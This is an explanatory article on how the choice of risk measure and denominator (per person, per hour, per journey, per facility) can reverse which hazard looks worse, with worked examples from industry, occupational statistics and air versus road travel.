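# How the choice of measure and denominator changes which risk looks worse

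## The parts of a risk figure and how a ranking reverses

A risk measure expresses harm as a number, nearly always a fraction. The numerator is the harm counted or expected, such as deaths, accidents, infections or lost years of life. The denominator is what that harm is divided by, such as people, years, hours, journeys or tonnes of product. A figure of 40 deaths per million workers per year has deaths in the numerator and both people and time in the denominator. Regulators, doctors, engineers and insurers use figures like this to rank hazards, and the ranking guides where they direct money and attention.

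Changing the denominator can reverse the ranking of two hazards even when the hazards themselves stay the same. Familiar examples come from transport, mining, energy and medicine. The same problem affects estimates of the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI, which people state per month, per new model, per decade, per century or with no period at all. The arithmetic is mostly multiplication, but it requires some care about what each kind of figure means.

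### Counts, rates, probabilities and hazard rates

A count is a numerator without a denominator. In 1988 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, a US trade body, printed a table of yearly deaths in the United States, with 46,200 from motor vehicles and 1,446 from pleasure boating. A coroner's office could use those numbers to plan its work, but they wouldn't help someone decide whether to go boating, because far fewer people go boating than ride in cars. The counts leave out exposure, the amount of contact with a hazard, which people measure in hours, kilometres, occasions or dose.

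*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), a paper on judging the safety of AI systems already in use, points out that a count of self-driving car crashes is not an estimate of risk on its own, because a fleet that drives more miles has more chances to crash. Likewise, an AI model with more users can have more failures than a rival without being less reliable.

Giving the exposure for only one of two risks doesn't help much in comparing them. The National Academies' *Improving Risk Communication* criticised a 1988 statement that radon in the home can be as risky as car accidents for anyone who lives with a certain concentration for 20 years. Among other faults, the statement did not give the respective levels of exposure. It included the number of years of exposure to radon but not the amount of driving.

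The choice of people in the denominator also matters. Epidemiologists try to include only the population at risk, meaning people who could suffer the harm. *Measures of Risk*, a lesson in the epidemiology textbook of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), uses the example of ovarian cancer. The denominator should exclude men and, ideally, women who have had their ovaries removed, though according to the lesson, excluding those women is usually impractical.

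In *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons*, the manual for chemical plant managers that contains the boating table, Covello, Slovic and Sandman (1988) object to dividing the deaths around a plant by the whole US population. They compare this to including nonsmokers when calculating the risk of smoking. A reader could easily mix populations when comparing figures from the manual's own tables. Nationally, lightning killed slightly more people than tornadoes, 0.5 against 0.4 per million per year. Another table gives the risk from tornadoes in the Midwest alone as 1 in 455,000 per year, or 2.2 per million. Tornadoes look more than four times as deadly as lightning if this figure is compared with the national one for lightning, but the tornado rate covers only people in the Midwest, while the lightning rate covers the whole country.

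A rate is a count divided by an amount of exposure or population. Some epidemiologists reserve the word for figures per unit of time, while people in transport and industry speak of death rates per kilometre or per tonne. Comparing denominators requires the broader sense.

A probability is the share of people in a group at the start of a stated period who suffer the event during it. Kalager, Adami and colleagues (2021), in *Cancer outcomes research*, insist that a reported risk must include its period. Without one, a "1 percent risk" could mean almost any level of danger.

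The CDC lesson works out both kinds of figure for a single study. Investigators followed 2,100 women for up to four years and found 16 new cases of heart disease. Dividing 16 by 2,100 gives a probability of 7.6 per 1,000 over four years, or about 1.9 per 1,000 per year. But 1,384 of the women dropped out, and dividing by 2,100 counts them all as having stayed healthy. The alternative is to divide by the total time the women were under observation and free of the disease, which was 6,400 person-years. This gives a rate of 2.5 cases per 1,000 person-years.

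Two groups can have the same probability of an event but different rates. *Common mistakes in biostatistics* gives a made-up example of six smokers and six non-smokers followed for one year. One person in each group dies, so the probability of death is 1 in 6 in both. But the smoker dies after six months and the non-smoker after twelve. One other person in each group leaves halfway through, so the smokers contribute 5 person-years and the non-smokers 5.5, which makes the rates 0.20 and 0.18 deaths per person-year.

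A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of a handbook from the US standards institute, likens it to the reading on a car's speedometer at one instant. Suppose that 1,000 pumps go into service, that 950 still work after twelve months, and that 19 of those fail in the thirteenth. The hazard rate for that month is 19/950, or 2 percent a month. The 50 pumps that failed earlier have dropped out of the sum. In symbols, if F(t) is the probability of failure by time t, and f(t) is the speed at which F is rising at that moment, then

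h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t)).

The hazard rates throughout a period determine the cumulative risk, the probability that the event happens at least once in that period.

Hazard rates change over time. For most products, according to NIST, the rate starts high, falls over the first weeks or months, stays roughly flat for most of the useful life, and rises again as parts wear out. Adding up person-years treats ten people followed for one year as equal to one person followed for ten, which assumes a constant rate. According to the CDC lesson, this assumption often fails for chronic diseases, because their risk grows with age.

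### Nine ways to express a risk of death

Even with the harm fixed as death, the choice of measure is wide. The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *The Risk Game*, calls it "surprisingly complex and judgmental" and lists nine possibilities, most of them with a chemical plant in mind:

- deaths per million people in the population
- deaths per million people within a given distance of the source
- deaths per unit of concentration
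- deaths per facility
- deaths per ton of toxic substance released into the air
- deaths per ton of that substance absorbed by people
- deaths per ton of chemical produced
- deaths per million dollars of product
- loss of life expectancy from exposure to the hazard

Eight of these measures have deaths as the numerator and differ only in the denominator. The ninth, loss of life expectancy, changes the numerator, because it is the average amount of life that a hazard takes from each member of a stated population. Covello and colleagues listed the first eight in 1988 and ended the list with "etc."; other possible measures include deaths per worker and deaths per shift. Slovic thinks that each measure carries its own set of values.

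Two invented chemical plants, North and South, illustrate how the choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. North causes an expected 0.2 deaths a year among its 40,000 neighbours, releases 10 tons of a toxic gas and makes 100,000 tons of chemical worth $100 million. South causes an expected 0.1 deaths a year among its 10,000 neighbours, releases 2 tons of the same gas and makes 20,000 tons of a more expensive chemical worth $80 million. Both are in a country of 100 million people.

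| Expected deaths per year, divided by | North | South | Worse plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility | 0.2 | 0.1 | North |
| Million people in the country | 0.002 | 0.001 | North |
| Million neighbours | 5 | 10 | South |
| Ton of gas released | 0.02 | 0.05 | South |
| Million tons of chemical made | 2 | 5 | South |
| Billion dollars of product | 2 | 1.25 | North |

Neither plant's manager would have to falsify anything to come out as the safer of the two.

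### The reversal rule

Two hazards can swap rank when the denominator changes. Suppose a job can be done with machine A or machine B. A causes 2 deaths per million hours of use and B causes 1, so B is safer per hour. But the job takes 1 hour with A and 4 hours with B. A million jobs would therefore take a million hours and cause 2 deaths with A, or take four million hours and cause 4 deaths with B, so A is safer per job.

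Call the first denominator D1 (here hours) and the second D2 (here jobs). To get from one rate to the other, multiply by the amount of D1 that goes into each unit of D2:

deaths per D2 = (deaths per D1) × (D1 per D2).

The D1 cancels, as kilometres do when somebody multiplies fuel per kilometre by kilometres per trip. Now write r for a hazard's rate per unit of D1 and u for its use of D1 per unit of D2. B is safer on the first denominator when r(B) is less than r(A). It is more dangerous on the second when r(B) × u(B) is greater than r(A) × u(A). Dividing both sides of that inequality by r(B) × u(A), which is B's rate times A's use, gives the condition for a reversal:

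u(B) / u(A) > r(A) / r(B).

The hazard with the lower risk per unit of D1 has the higher risk per unit of D2 if the factor by which it uses more D1 is larger than the factor by which its rate is lower. Machine B's hourly rate is half of A's, but B needs four times as many hours, so B is worse per job. If the job took 2 hours with B, the machines would tie per job, and if it took an hour and a half, B would be safer both per hour and per job. The same test works for the two plants. South kills 2.5 times as many people as North per ton of gas released, but North releases five times as much gas, so North is worse per facility.

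Changing the numerator involves the same algebra. Multiplying deaths per hour by the years of life lost per death gives years of life lost per hour, so a hazard with fewer deaths per hour can rank as worse if it kills much younger people.

Hospitals face this choice when they track urinary infections from catheters, which they can measure per catheter day (a day on which a patient had a catheter in) or per patient day. *Dropping the urine culture*, a study of one attempt to reduce these infections, recorded 368 of them over 204,411 catheter days and 1,260,713 patient days. That is 1.80 infections per 1,000 catheter days but 0.29 per 1,000 patient days. The second rate is lower because patients had a catheter on 16.2 percent of their days, and 1.80 × 0.162 = 0.29.

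The US guidance on these infections, *Strategies to prevent catheter-associated urinary tract infections in acute-care hospitals*, lists both catheter days and patient days as denominators, and notes that patient days may suit a ward better once it has substantially reduced its catheter use. Staff tend to remove the low-risk catheters, which leaves the remaining ones in riskier patients. Suppose a ward with 10,000 patient days in each period cuts its catheter days from 2,000 to 1,000, and its infections fall from 4 to 3. Its infection rate rises from 2 to 3 per 1,000 catheter days but falls from 4 to 3 per 10,000 patient days. A manager who watched only the catheter-day rate would conclude that the programme to reduce catheter use had failed.

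The ward also shows a limit of the rule. Multiplying r by u is exact when both describe the same body of exposure. It can be badly wrong when r is an average from one setting and u is the use in another, because the rate may differ between settings. According to Covello and colleagues' appendix, speeding home from a party just before dawn is about a hundred times as dangerous as driving to the supermarket, so an average death rate per mile would give a poor estimate of the risk of either trip.

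### When the order cannot change

If both hazards use the same amount of D1 per unit of D2, the ratio u(B)/u(A) is 1 and no reversal can happen, because changing the denominator multiplies both rates by the same factor. The boating table therefore has the same order by deaths as by deaths per million people, since every entry is divided by the same US population. For the same reason, North stays worse than South when the divisor changes from facilities to the population of the country. If the hazard with the lower rate per unit of D1 also uses less D1 per unit of D2, it is safer on both denominators, so a reversal requires it to use more.

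Changing only the format of risk figures cannot change their ranking, provided the reader remembers that a bigger number after "one in" means a smaller risk. For example, Covello and colleagues express one lifetime risk as 0.0014, 0.14 percent, one in 710, and 1.4 deaths in a community of a thousand, which are all the same apart from rounding. They advise using one denominator throughout a table, even where that produces awkward decimals.

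Format can still change what people choose when the risks are identical. Slovic describes an experiment in which McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky had people choose between surgery and radiation as if they were lung cancer patients. One group read the chances of being alive at various times after treatment, such as 68 percent one year after surgery. Another group read the same information as chances of having died, which made the one-year figure for surgery 32 percent. In the first group 18 percent chose radiation, compared with 44 percent in the second, and the effect was as strong among physicians as among laypeople.

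A fairly reliable way to tell the two kinds of change apart is to ask whether the conversion requires another fact about the hazard. Converting 0.14 percent to 1.4 per thousand requires none, but converting deaths per hour to deaths per job requires the length of the job, and converting deaths to lost life expectancy requires the ages of the dead.

A rate of 12 deaths per million per year can be restated as an average of 1 per million per month, but that average applies to every month only if the hazard rate is constant. Suppose one hazard kills 6 people per million in its first month and nobody afterwards, while another kills 1 per million every month. The first hazard is six times as deadly over the first month but half as deadly over the year, with 6 deaths per million compared with 12.

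## Risk per year and risk per hour of exposure

Most tables of risk give deaths per person per year. But people spend very different amounts of time on different activities, and many never do a particular activity. A rare pastime can therefore look negligible or alarming depending on whether the denominator is the whole population, the people who take part, or the hours they spend on it.

### Everyone, participants and hours

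Morrall's 1986 article on US safety regulation, *A Review of the Record*, puts yearly deaths at 13 for hang gliding and 600 for mining. Dividing both numbers by a US population of 220 million makes mining 46 times as deadly. But hardly anybody in that population goes hang gliding. Among people who do, the annual risk is 4.3 in 10,000, compared with 5.5 in 10,000 for miners, which makes mining only about 1.3 times as deadly.

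The last step is to divide each annual risk by the hours of exposure in a year. Morrall assumes 2,000 hours a year for a miner and 10 for a swimmer. If hang glider pilots also spend 10 hours a year in the air, which is a guess, an hour of hang gliding is about 160 times as deadly as an hour of mining.

| Deaths per year, divided by | Hang gliding | Mining |
|---|---|---|
| Million US residents | 0.06 | 2.7 |
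| Million participants | 430 | 550 |
| Million hours (assumed) | 43 | 0.28 |

Hang gliding's risk per hour is a smaller number than its risk per year because an hour is shorter, but its risk relative to mining has risen at each step.

Dividing by hours treats every hour as equally risky, which Morrall doubts is true of activities that take skill. A pilot who flies ten hours a year might even have a lower annual risk than someone who tries it once for an hour. For smoking, by contrast, he thinks ten times as many cigarettes probably bring considerably more than ten times the risk.

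Compilers of risk tables often divide by participants in some rows and by the whole population in others. The Chemical Manufacturers Association warned about this in its 1988 manual, because it misleads in the same way as comparing tornado risk in the Midwest with lightning risk nationwide. The manual lists a national rate of 6 deaths per million people for pleasure boating, with a note that the rate per million boaters would be higher. If one American in ten went boating, that rate would be 60. Using it in the same table would move boating above drowning (37) and fires (30), whose rates would still be based on the whole population.

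The US Department of Transportation's *A Comparison of Risk* gives accidental death rates for 1999 to 2003 both per resident per year and per vehicle mile. Motorcycle accidents killed 1 in 91,500 residents a year and motor vehicle accidents killed 1 in 7,700, so motorcycles look about twelve times safer by that measure, but they were 24 times as deadly per vehicle mile.

### The fatal accident frequency rate

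Chemical engineers have a standard hourly measure, the fatal accident frequency rate, which is the number of deaths per 100 million hours of exposure. A thousand people who each work 2,000 hours a year for 50 years work 100 million hours in total, so the rate is roughly how many of them would die in accidents at work.

Bulloch, in *The Development and Application of Quantitative Risk Criteria for Chemical Processes*, describes how the British company ICI began using the rate in designing new plants in the early 1970s. His tables put the chemical industry at 3.5, coal mining at 40, professional boxers at 7,000 and jockeys in jump races at 50,000. They also include activities outside work, such as staying at home (3) and rock climbing (4,000). Converting these rates to annual risks requires knowing how many hours a year people spend on each activity. The hours below are illustrative assumptions,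 not Bulloch's figures.

| Activity | Deaths per 100 million hours | Assumed hours a year | Deaths per 10,000 people a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying at home | 3 | 5,000 | 1.5 |
| Chemical industry | 3.5 | 2,000 | 0.7 |
| Coal mining | 40 | 2,000 | 8 |
| Rock climbing | 4,000 | 10 | 4 |
| Professional boxing | 7,000 | 10 | 7 |
| Jump racing | 50,000 | 10 | 50 |

An hour of boxing is 175 times as dangerous as an hour of coal mining, but the miner has a slightly higher annual risk because he works 200 times as many hours as the boxer spends in the ring. The boxer's annual risk would be higher if he spent more than about 11.4 hours a year in the ring. Similarly, staying at home is slightly safer per hour than working in the chemical industry but about twice as dangerous per year, because people spend so much more time at home.

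Morrall's annual figures for the United States are also nearly equal, at 5.5 in 10,000 for mining and 5.4 in 10,000 for boxing. The boxing figure is based on only three deaths a year, and a fourth would have raised it to 7.2. Counting participants is also difficult. In notes on hazardous sports, the Society of Actuaries said that all the boxing deaths it recorded were among professionals, but that its count of participants included some amateurs. Including the amateurs makes professional boxing look safer than it is.

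### Starr on voluntary and involuntary risks

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr used an hourly measure of risk to study how safe a new technology needs to be. He assumed that society learns by trial and error to strike a reasonable balance between risks and benefits, and that accident records therefore show which risks people accept.

*Cognitive Processes and Societal Risk Taking*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, describes Starr's method. For each activity, Starr estimated the expected deaths per person per hour of exposure and plotted them against the annual benefit in dollars. For voluntary activities, such as hunting, skiing and smoking, he measured the benefit as the amount the average participant spent. For involuntary ones, such as electricity generation, he used the activity's contribution to a person's income.

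Starr concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times as great as involuntary risks that bring the same benefit, and that the acceptable risk rises with about the third power of the benefit, so doubling the benefit makes about eight times the risk acceptable. He also noticed that the voluntary risks were similar to the risk of dying from disease, which he thought people might use as a psychological yardstick.

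Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, refitted these relationships to Starr's own data and found that risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit for voluntary activities and with about the sixth power for involuntary ones. Curves with such different slopes can't stay 1,000 times apart. Each doubling of the benefit would divide the ratio between them by about 18 (2 to the power of 4.2), and eventually the curves would cross. Otway and Cohen thought that personal control probably does affect which risks people accept, but that any numerical ratio based on these data was speculative.

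The involuntary curve had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so he placed that point arbitrarily along the benefit axis. Otway and Cohen left it out and fitted a curve to the other three.

Electric power's position was also doubtful. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year by estimating how much national income would disappear without it. Otway and Cohen showed that a method based on the utility industry's output gave only about $100. On a third-power curve, a tenth of the benefit corresponds to a thousandth of the acceptable risk. With the lower value, electricity's risk would therefore be about 1,000 times the level on Starr's involuntary curve, which would put it roughly on his voluntary curve.

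Starr had also found that the danger of miners' work rose with the third power of their wages. Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour as pay for the work itself, leaving only the part that might compensate for danger. The relationship then became roughly linear.

Slovic and colleagues object to a different idea, that past behaviour reveals what people find acceptable. Car buyers, for example, can't express a preference for safer designs if they don't know such designs are possible.

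Otway and Cohen kept Starr's hourly measure, so their results do not show how much of the gap depends on it. Suppose an involuntary hazard such as earthquakes threatens people for all 8,760 hours of the year, while a voluntary sport takes up 50 hours. If the sport is 1,000 times as dangerous per hour, it is only 5.7 times as dangerous per year. For somebody who does it for less than 8.76 hours a year, the sport is less dangerous per year than earthquakes. Starr's factor of 1,000 has no single annual equivalent, because the conversion depends on how long people are exposed to each hazard. Commercial aviation, which Starr also classed as involuntary, would give a very different result from earthquakes because passengers spend few hours in the air.

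### What counts as an hour of exposure

The length of a boxing match is easy to measure, but for some other hazards it is unclear when exposure begins and ends. Suppose that a vaccine kills one recipient in a million. This risk per dose is the same however exposure is defined, but the risk per hour is not. If exposure lasts for the one minute of the injection, the rate is 6,000 deaths per 100 million hours, close to that of boxing. If it lasts for the two weeks in which a reaction might appear, the rate is 0.3, less than a tenth of the chemical industry's.

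The hourly risk of owning a handgun also depends on which hours count as exposure. An owner might handle the gun for ten hours a year but keep it in the house for all 8,760. Using the longer time makes the owner's hourly risk 876 times lower, and it isn't obvious whether the hours of everyone else in the house should count too.

People who live near a chemical plant could count as exposed whenever they are at home, or only while gas is escaping. If the plant leaks for one hour every ten years, counting only that hour gives a rate 87,600 times as high as counting every hour of the ten years. For risks to the general public, Bulloch uses deaths per person per year, which avoids having to decide which hours count as exposure.

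The choice of which hours to count makes a smaller difference for smoking, one of Starr's voluntary activities. Morrall puts a smoker's annual risk of death from smoking at 3 in 1,000. Spread over every hour of the year, that is 34 deaths per 100 million hours. If we count only the time spent smoking, and assume it is two hours a day, the rate is about 410 deaths per 100 million hours.

The difficulty also arises at work. Bulloch works through an imaginary reactor that detonates about once in 14 years, or 0.071 times a year. Four operators take turns to supervise it, each spends a sixth of the shift near it, and one detonation in 20 would kill an operator who was there. One operator's annual risk is therefore

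0.071 × 1/4 × 1/6 × 1/20 = 0.00015.

Dividing the operator's annual risk by the 2,200 hours worked in a year gives just under 7 deaths per 100 million hours, about twice the industry's average. But the operator spends only about 367 of those hours near the reactor, and dividing by that number gives 40 deaths per 100 million hours, the same rate as for coal mining.

Bulloch needed the lower figure because ICI also expressed its limit in hours worked. The company wanted no employee on a new plant to face a greater risk than ICI's average over its safest ten consecutive years. In the example, spending £2,000 on a better protective system makes the reactor 15 times safer with either denominator.

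### Hours in official injury statistics

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics used to divide deaths at work by the number of workers. Northwood (2010), in *Change to Hours-Based Fatality Rates in the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries*, explains why it switched to hours in 2009: a rate per worker ignores how long each worker is exposed to the danger. The old and new formulas are

deaths per 100,000 workers = (deaths / workers) × 100,000

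deaths per 100,000 full-time equivalents = (deaths / total hours worked) × 200,000,000.

The 200 million is the number of hours that 100,000 people work in a year at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. The fatal accident frequency rate is per 100 million hours, so halving a US rate converts it to that measure. Smith (2013), in *Injuries, illnesses, and fatal injuries in mining in 2010*, reports 19.8 deaths per 100,000 full-time equivalents, which is 9.9 per 100 million hours. That is about a quarter of Bulloch's figure for coal mining, although Smith's figure also includes oil and gas workers.

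Measuring risk per hour instead of per year raises the rates of groups with many part-time workers and lowers the rates of groups that work long hours. The Bureau has both kinds of rate only for 2006 and 2007, so the clearest examples of a change in rank are from those years.

| Group, 2007 | Deaths per 100,000 workers | Deaths per 100,000 full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Workers aged 18 to 19 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
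| Workers aged 35 to 44 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Leisure and hospitality | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Manufacturing | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Roofers | 29.4 | 33.4 |
| Farmers and ranchers | 39.5 | 36.0 |

Leisure and hospitality has a higher risk than manufacturing when risk is measured per hour worked instead of per worker. The ranking of age groups changes too. People aged 18 and 19 have a lower risk per worker than any age group between 20 and 44, but a slightly higher risk per hour than all of them. The ten high-risk occupations that Northwood lists stay in the same order, although roofers come much closer to farmers because roofers lose working time to bad weather, while farmers work long weeks and rarely take time off.

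The hourly rates can also count a person's death and working hours under different jobs. According to the handbook page for the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries*, the Bureau assigns a death to the job the person was doing at the time, but all of a person's hours to their main job. If a falling tree kills a truck driver who cuts timber at weekends, the death counts towards logging, but the hours spent cutting timber count towards truck driving.

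Rates per worker are still published. The National Safety Council's *Work-related Fatality Trends* gives 2.9 preventable deaths per 100,000 workers for 2024, a figure that excludes homicides and suicides.

Rates per hour and per year match Oi's distinction in *Safety at Any Price?* between exposure risk, which belongs to a particular activity, and injury risk, which a person accumulates over a month or a year. US miners worked an average of 49 hours a week in 2007. Their death rate was 21.4 per 100,000 full-time equivalents, each representing 2,000 hours of work, and 25.1 per 100,000 workers. The first rate is better for comparing mining with other work hour for hour, while the second is a better estimate of a miner's chance of dying at work that year.

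## Travel deaths per kilometre, per hour and per journey

Statisticians divide travel deaths by distance, by hours and by journeys, and a widely copied British table does all three. It apparently comes from an article by Roger Ford in the magazine *Modern Railways* in October 2000, which drew on a survey by the government's transport department. People usually label the table 1990 to 2000, but it probably covers 1990 to 1999. It came out before the end of 2000, and the department published average casualty rates for 1990 to 1999, according to Hansard (2001), the official record of Parliament.

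| | Deaths per billion km | Deaths per billion hours | Deaths per billion journeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 0.05 | 30.8 | 117 |
| Bus | 0.4 | 11.1 | 4.3 |
| Rail | 0.6 | 30 | 20 |
| Van | 1.2 | 60 | 20 |
| Water | 2.6 | 50 | 90 |
| Car | 3.1 | 130 | 40 |
| Bicycle | 44.6 | 550 | 170 |
| Foot | 54.2 | 220 | 40 |
| Motorcycle | 108.9 | 4,840 | 1,640 |

Air travel is the safest of the nine modes of transport per kilometre, the third safest per hour and the third most dangerous per journey. Car travel has 62 times as many deaths per kilometre as air travel and about four times as many per hour, but a third as many per journey.

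Dividing deaths per journey by deaths per kilometre gives the length of an average journey. For air, 117 divided by 0.05 is 2,340 km, and for cars, 40 divided by 3.1 is about 13 km. The average flight is therefore about 180 times as long as the average car trip. Driving has 62 times the death rate of flying per kilometre, but because 180 is more than 62, flying has the higher death rate per journey, as the reversal rule predicts. Flying still has the lower death rate per hour because the plane is only about 15 times as fast as the car. Walking is 17 times as deadly as driving per kilometre but equally deadly per journey, since the average walk is only about 700 metres.

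Some versions of the table add the Space Shuttle, with 17 million deaths per billion journeys, 70,000 per billion hours and 6.6 per billion kilometres. The last figure looks too high. The Shuttle orbited at about 28,000 km per hour, and dividing 70,000 by 28,000 gives 2.5 deaths per billion kilometres, slightly fewer than for a car. Yet an astronaut had about a 1 in 59 chance of dying on each mission, 425,000 times the risk of a car trip. One crew died during launch and the other during re-entry, so the millions of kilometres each mission travelled in orbit increased the denominator without adding any deaths.

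### Is flying really worse per journey?

The figure of 117 deaths per billion air journeys is less reliable than the one for cars. Hansard (2002) gives the transport department's figures for 1998, 1999 and 2000. Cars had 4 deaths per 100 million journeys in each year, which matches the table. Air had 0, 6 and 4, an average of 3.3 (33 per billion), so flying was slightly safer than driving per journey in those years.

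Other sources disagree about the size of the gap, and some about its direction. In *Transport safety* (2009), a report for the RAC Foundation, Elliott used data from British regulators and transport bodies and found a much higher risk per flight. *Crash Risks in EU Transport* (1999), from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), has no figures per journey, but in its data air travel is already worse than car travel per hour. The table below gives the air death rate divided by the car death rate, so a number above 1 means flying looks worse.

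| Air risk divided by car risk | Per km | Per hour | Per journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| British table, 1990 to 2000 | 0.016 | 0.24 | 2.9 |
| ETSC, 1995 to 1997 | 0.10 | 1.2 | no figure |
| Hansard, average of 1998 to 2000 | no figure | no figure | 0.8 |
| Elliott, mostly mid-2000s | 0.04 | 0.76 | 8.1 |

The figures disagree partly because they cover different airlines. The parliamentary figures include only British airlines, while Elliott says that his figure per trip looks high partly because it reflects airlines worldwide. Chance also matters, because a single crash can decide a country's figure for a year. In an older British series in Hansard, air deaths per billion kilometres were 0.0 in 1978, 0.2 in 1979 and 2.0 in 1980. The British rate rounded to 0.0 in every year from 2011 to 2021, according to a government answer on the website Parallel Parliament. The claim that flying is deadlier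 than driving per journey was therefore probably right for the world's airlines but is doubtful for British ones.

### Why the length of a flight hardly matters

Barnett (2007), an MIT statistician who has specialised in airline safety, argues in *Measure for Measure* that each extra kilometre of a flight adds almost no danger. If he is right, deaths per kilometre is a poor guide to the risk of a flight, because dividing by distance treats every kilometre as equally dangerous.

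A long flight differs from a short one mainly in spending more time at cruising altitude. Of the 15 scheduled US domestic jet flights that had fatal accidents from 1987 to 2006, only one was cruising when the emergency began. Those 15 flights were also shorter than average, with a mean planned distance of 626 miles compared with about 750 for all US domestic jet flights. If cruising were a major source of danger, long flights would be over-represented among the crashes. Barnett concludes from this that every flight carries nearly the same risk of death, whatever its length.

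Fifteen accidents is a small sample, but larger samples show the same pattern. American Scientist's *Flying and Driving after the September 11 Attacks* (2003) cites a Boeing study of 7,071 airline deaths worldwide from 1991 to 2000, in which 95 percent occurred during takeoff, climb, descent or landing. If cruising accounts for one-fifteenth of the risk of an average flight, and that part grows in proportion to distance, a flight with twice as much cruising would be only about 7 percent more dangerous.

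Barnett gives the example of a trip from Montreal to Vancouver. Someone who stops at Toronto and Calgary takes off and lands three times, so the trip is roughly three times as risky as a nonstop flight. But the distance and the time in the air are practically the same, so the two itineraries would appear nearly equally risky if we calculated their risks from deaths per kilometre or per hour.

The same effect complicates comparisons between flying and other transport. In the ETSC data, air travel has twice as many deaths per kilometre as rail, but the council notes that longer flights are safer than train journeys of similar length. The average rate per kilometre overstates the risk of long flights and understates the risk of short ones.

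### Barnett's nine measures and the Q-statistic

Barnett found nine recently used measures of airline safety in a quick web search. He has doubts about using distance and hours as denominators, and he also objects to most of the numerators.

Counting fatal accidents treats a crash that kills one passenger out of 300 the same as one that kills all 300. In 1991 the pilots of a Nigerian jet had to land in a field in the dark, and 44 passengers survived while four died. The accident would count the same if everyone had died. Counting deaths, by contrast, makes the result depend on how many people were aboard. A crash into a mountain that kills 120 passengers adds three times as many deaths as one that kills 40, but it doesn't show that flying is three times as dangerous.

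Counting all accidents, fatal or not, would give steadier numbers because there are many more of them. But the count would include accidents in which nobody died, such as the 1983 Air Canada flight that ran out of fuel at cruising altitude and landed on an abandoned airstrip. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, accidents to US domestic jets more than doubled, while those that killed more than half the passengers fell by a factor of eight.

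Barnett prefers the Q-statistic, or death risk per randomly chosen flight. It is the probability that a passenger who picks a flight at random, and then a seat on it at random, will not survive. If N is the number of flights and x is the fraction of passengers who die on each one, then

Q = (x₁ + x₂ + ... + x_N) / N.

Nearly all the x's are zero. Suppose that in a million flights one crash kills everybody aboard and another kills 15 passengers out of 250. The first crash contributes 1 and the second contributes 15/250, or 0.06, so Q is 1.06 per million flights. The fatal accident rate is 2 per million flights.

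If the measures all rose and fell together, the choice between them wouldn't matter much. To check, Barnett calculated all nine for US domestic airline flights in each year from 1987 to 2006 and correlated the other eight with Q. A correlation of 1 would mean that two measures move perfectly together, and 0 that they are unrelated.

| Harm counted | Divided by | Correlation with Q |
|---|---|---|
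| Passenger deaths | Passenger miles | 0.57 |
| Passenger deaths | Passengers carried | 0.56 |
| Planes destroyed | Departures | 0.56 |
| Passenger deaths | Population | 0.53 |
| Fatal accidents | Departures | 0.41 |
| Fatal accidents | Hours flown | 0.35 |
| All accidents | Hours flown | −0.13 |
| All accidents | Departures | −0.18 |

With only 20 annual values, a correlation weaker than about 0.44 in either direction could plausibly be due to chance. The two negative correlations are therefore weak evidence that years with more accidents are safer for passengers, but they also don't support using accidents as a stand-in for the risk of death.

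Because the Q-statistic is based on choosing a flight first and then a passenger, a flight with 20 people aboard counts as much as one with 300. A randomly chosen passenger, however, is 15 times as likely to be on the larger plane. If small planes crash more often, Q will overstate the risk to a typical passenger. Deaths per passenger carried avoids this problem, but it depends on how full the planes that crash happen to be.

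### Flying or driving the same trip

In the late 1980s, the most widely quoted death rates in the United States were 0.6 per billion miles by air and 24 by road, which made flying look 40 times safer than driving. *Is It Safer to Fly or Drive?* (Evans, Frick and Schwing, 1990) gave three reasons to reject that comparison.

First, the air rate was passenger deaths per passenger mile, while the road rate was all deaths, including those of pedestrians, per vehicle mile. *To Drive or To Fly* (Ladkin, 1997) calculates the 1987 road rate as 24 deaths per billion vehicle miles, from 46,386 deaths over 1,924 billion miles. Counting only the deaths of car drivers and the miles driven by cars gives 12.6 per billion. This is a true rate per person, because every moving car has exactly one driver.

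Second, people who drive instead of flying mostly use rural interstates, where the death rate was about half the average. Third, risk varies widely between drivers. A sober 40-year-old who wore a seat belt and drove a heavy car on rural interstates had a death rate of about 0.8 per billion miles. The rate for a drunk 18-year-old man who wore no seat belt and drove a light car on average roads was over 1,000 times as high. Evans and colleagues concluded that the low-risk driver was slightly less likely to die driving 600 miles on interstates than flying the same distance by airline.

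Sivak, Weintraub and Flannagan (1991) replied in *Nonstop Flying Is Safer Than Driving* that the risk of flying depends on the number of flights. The average airline trip in the earlier calculation was 880 miles and involved about 1.6 flights. According to Ladkin, they estimated 244 deaths per billion passengers on a single flight. Dividing that by the low-risk driver's 0.804 deaths per billion miles gives a break-even distance of 303 miles, beyond which a nonstop flight is safer than driving. The distance rises to 606 miles with two flights and 909 with three. For an average driver taking a nonstop flight, it was 37 miles.

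Ladkin reports that Barnett also responded, objecting that the airline data mixed jets with propeller planes, which crashed much more often. On jets alone the risk was 1 in 9.9 million per flight, which put the low-risk driver's break-even distance at about 130 miles. The estimate for that driver had fallen from 600 miles to 130, although the driver's own risk had not changed.

Sivak and Flannagan repeated the exercise in the 2003 American Scientist article, partly because many Americans had stopped flying after the attacks of September 11, 2001. On ten major US airlines, 433 passengers died from 1992 to 2001, including 232 on the four hijacked planes. The airlines had flown 54 million nonstop flights with an average of 101.9 passengers, so the risk per passenger per flight was

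433 / (54,061,237 × 101.9) = 78.6 per billion.

On rural interstates, 1,511 drivers died in 2000 over 345 billion kilometres, or 4.4 per billion kilometres. The average driver's break-even distance for a nonstop flight was therefore 78.6/4.4, or 18 km. Leaving out the hijacked planes would reduce it to about 8 km. If the low-risk driver was still about eight times safer than average, as in the 1991 figures, that driver's break-even distance would be roughly 150 km, which is shorter than most flights.

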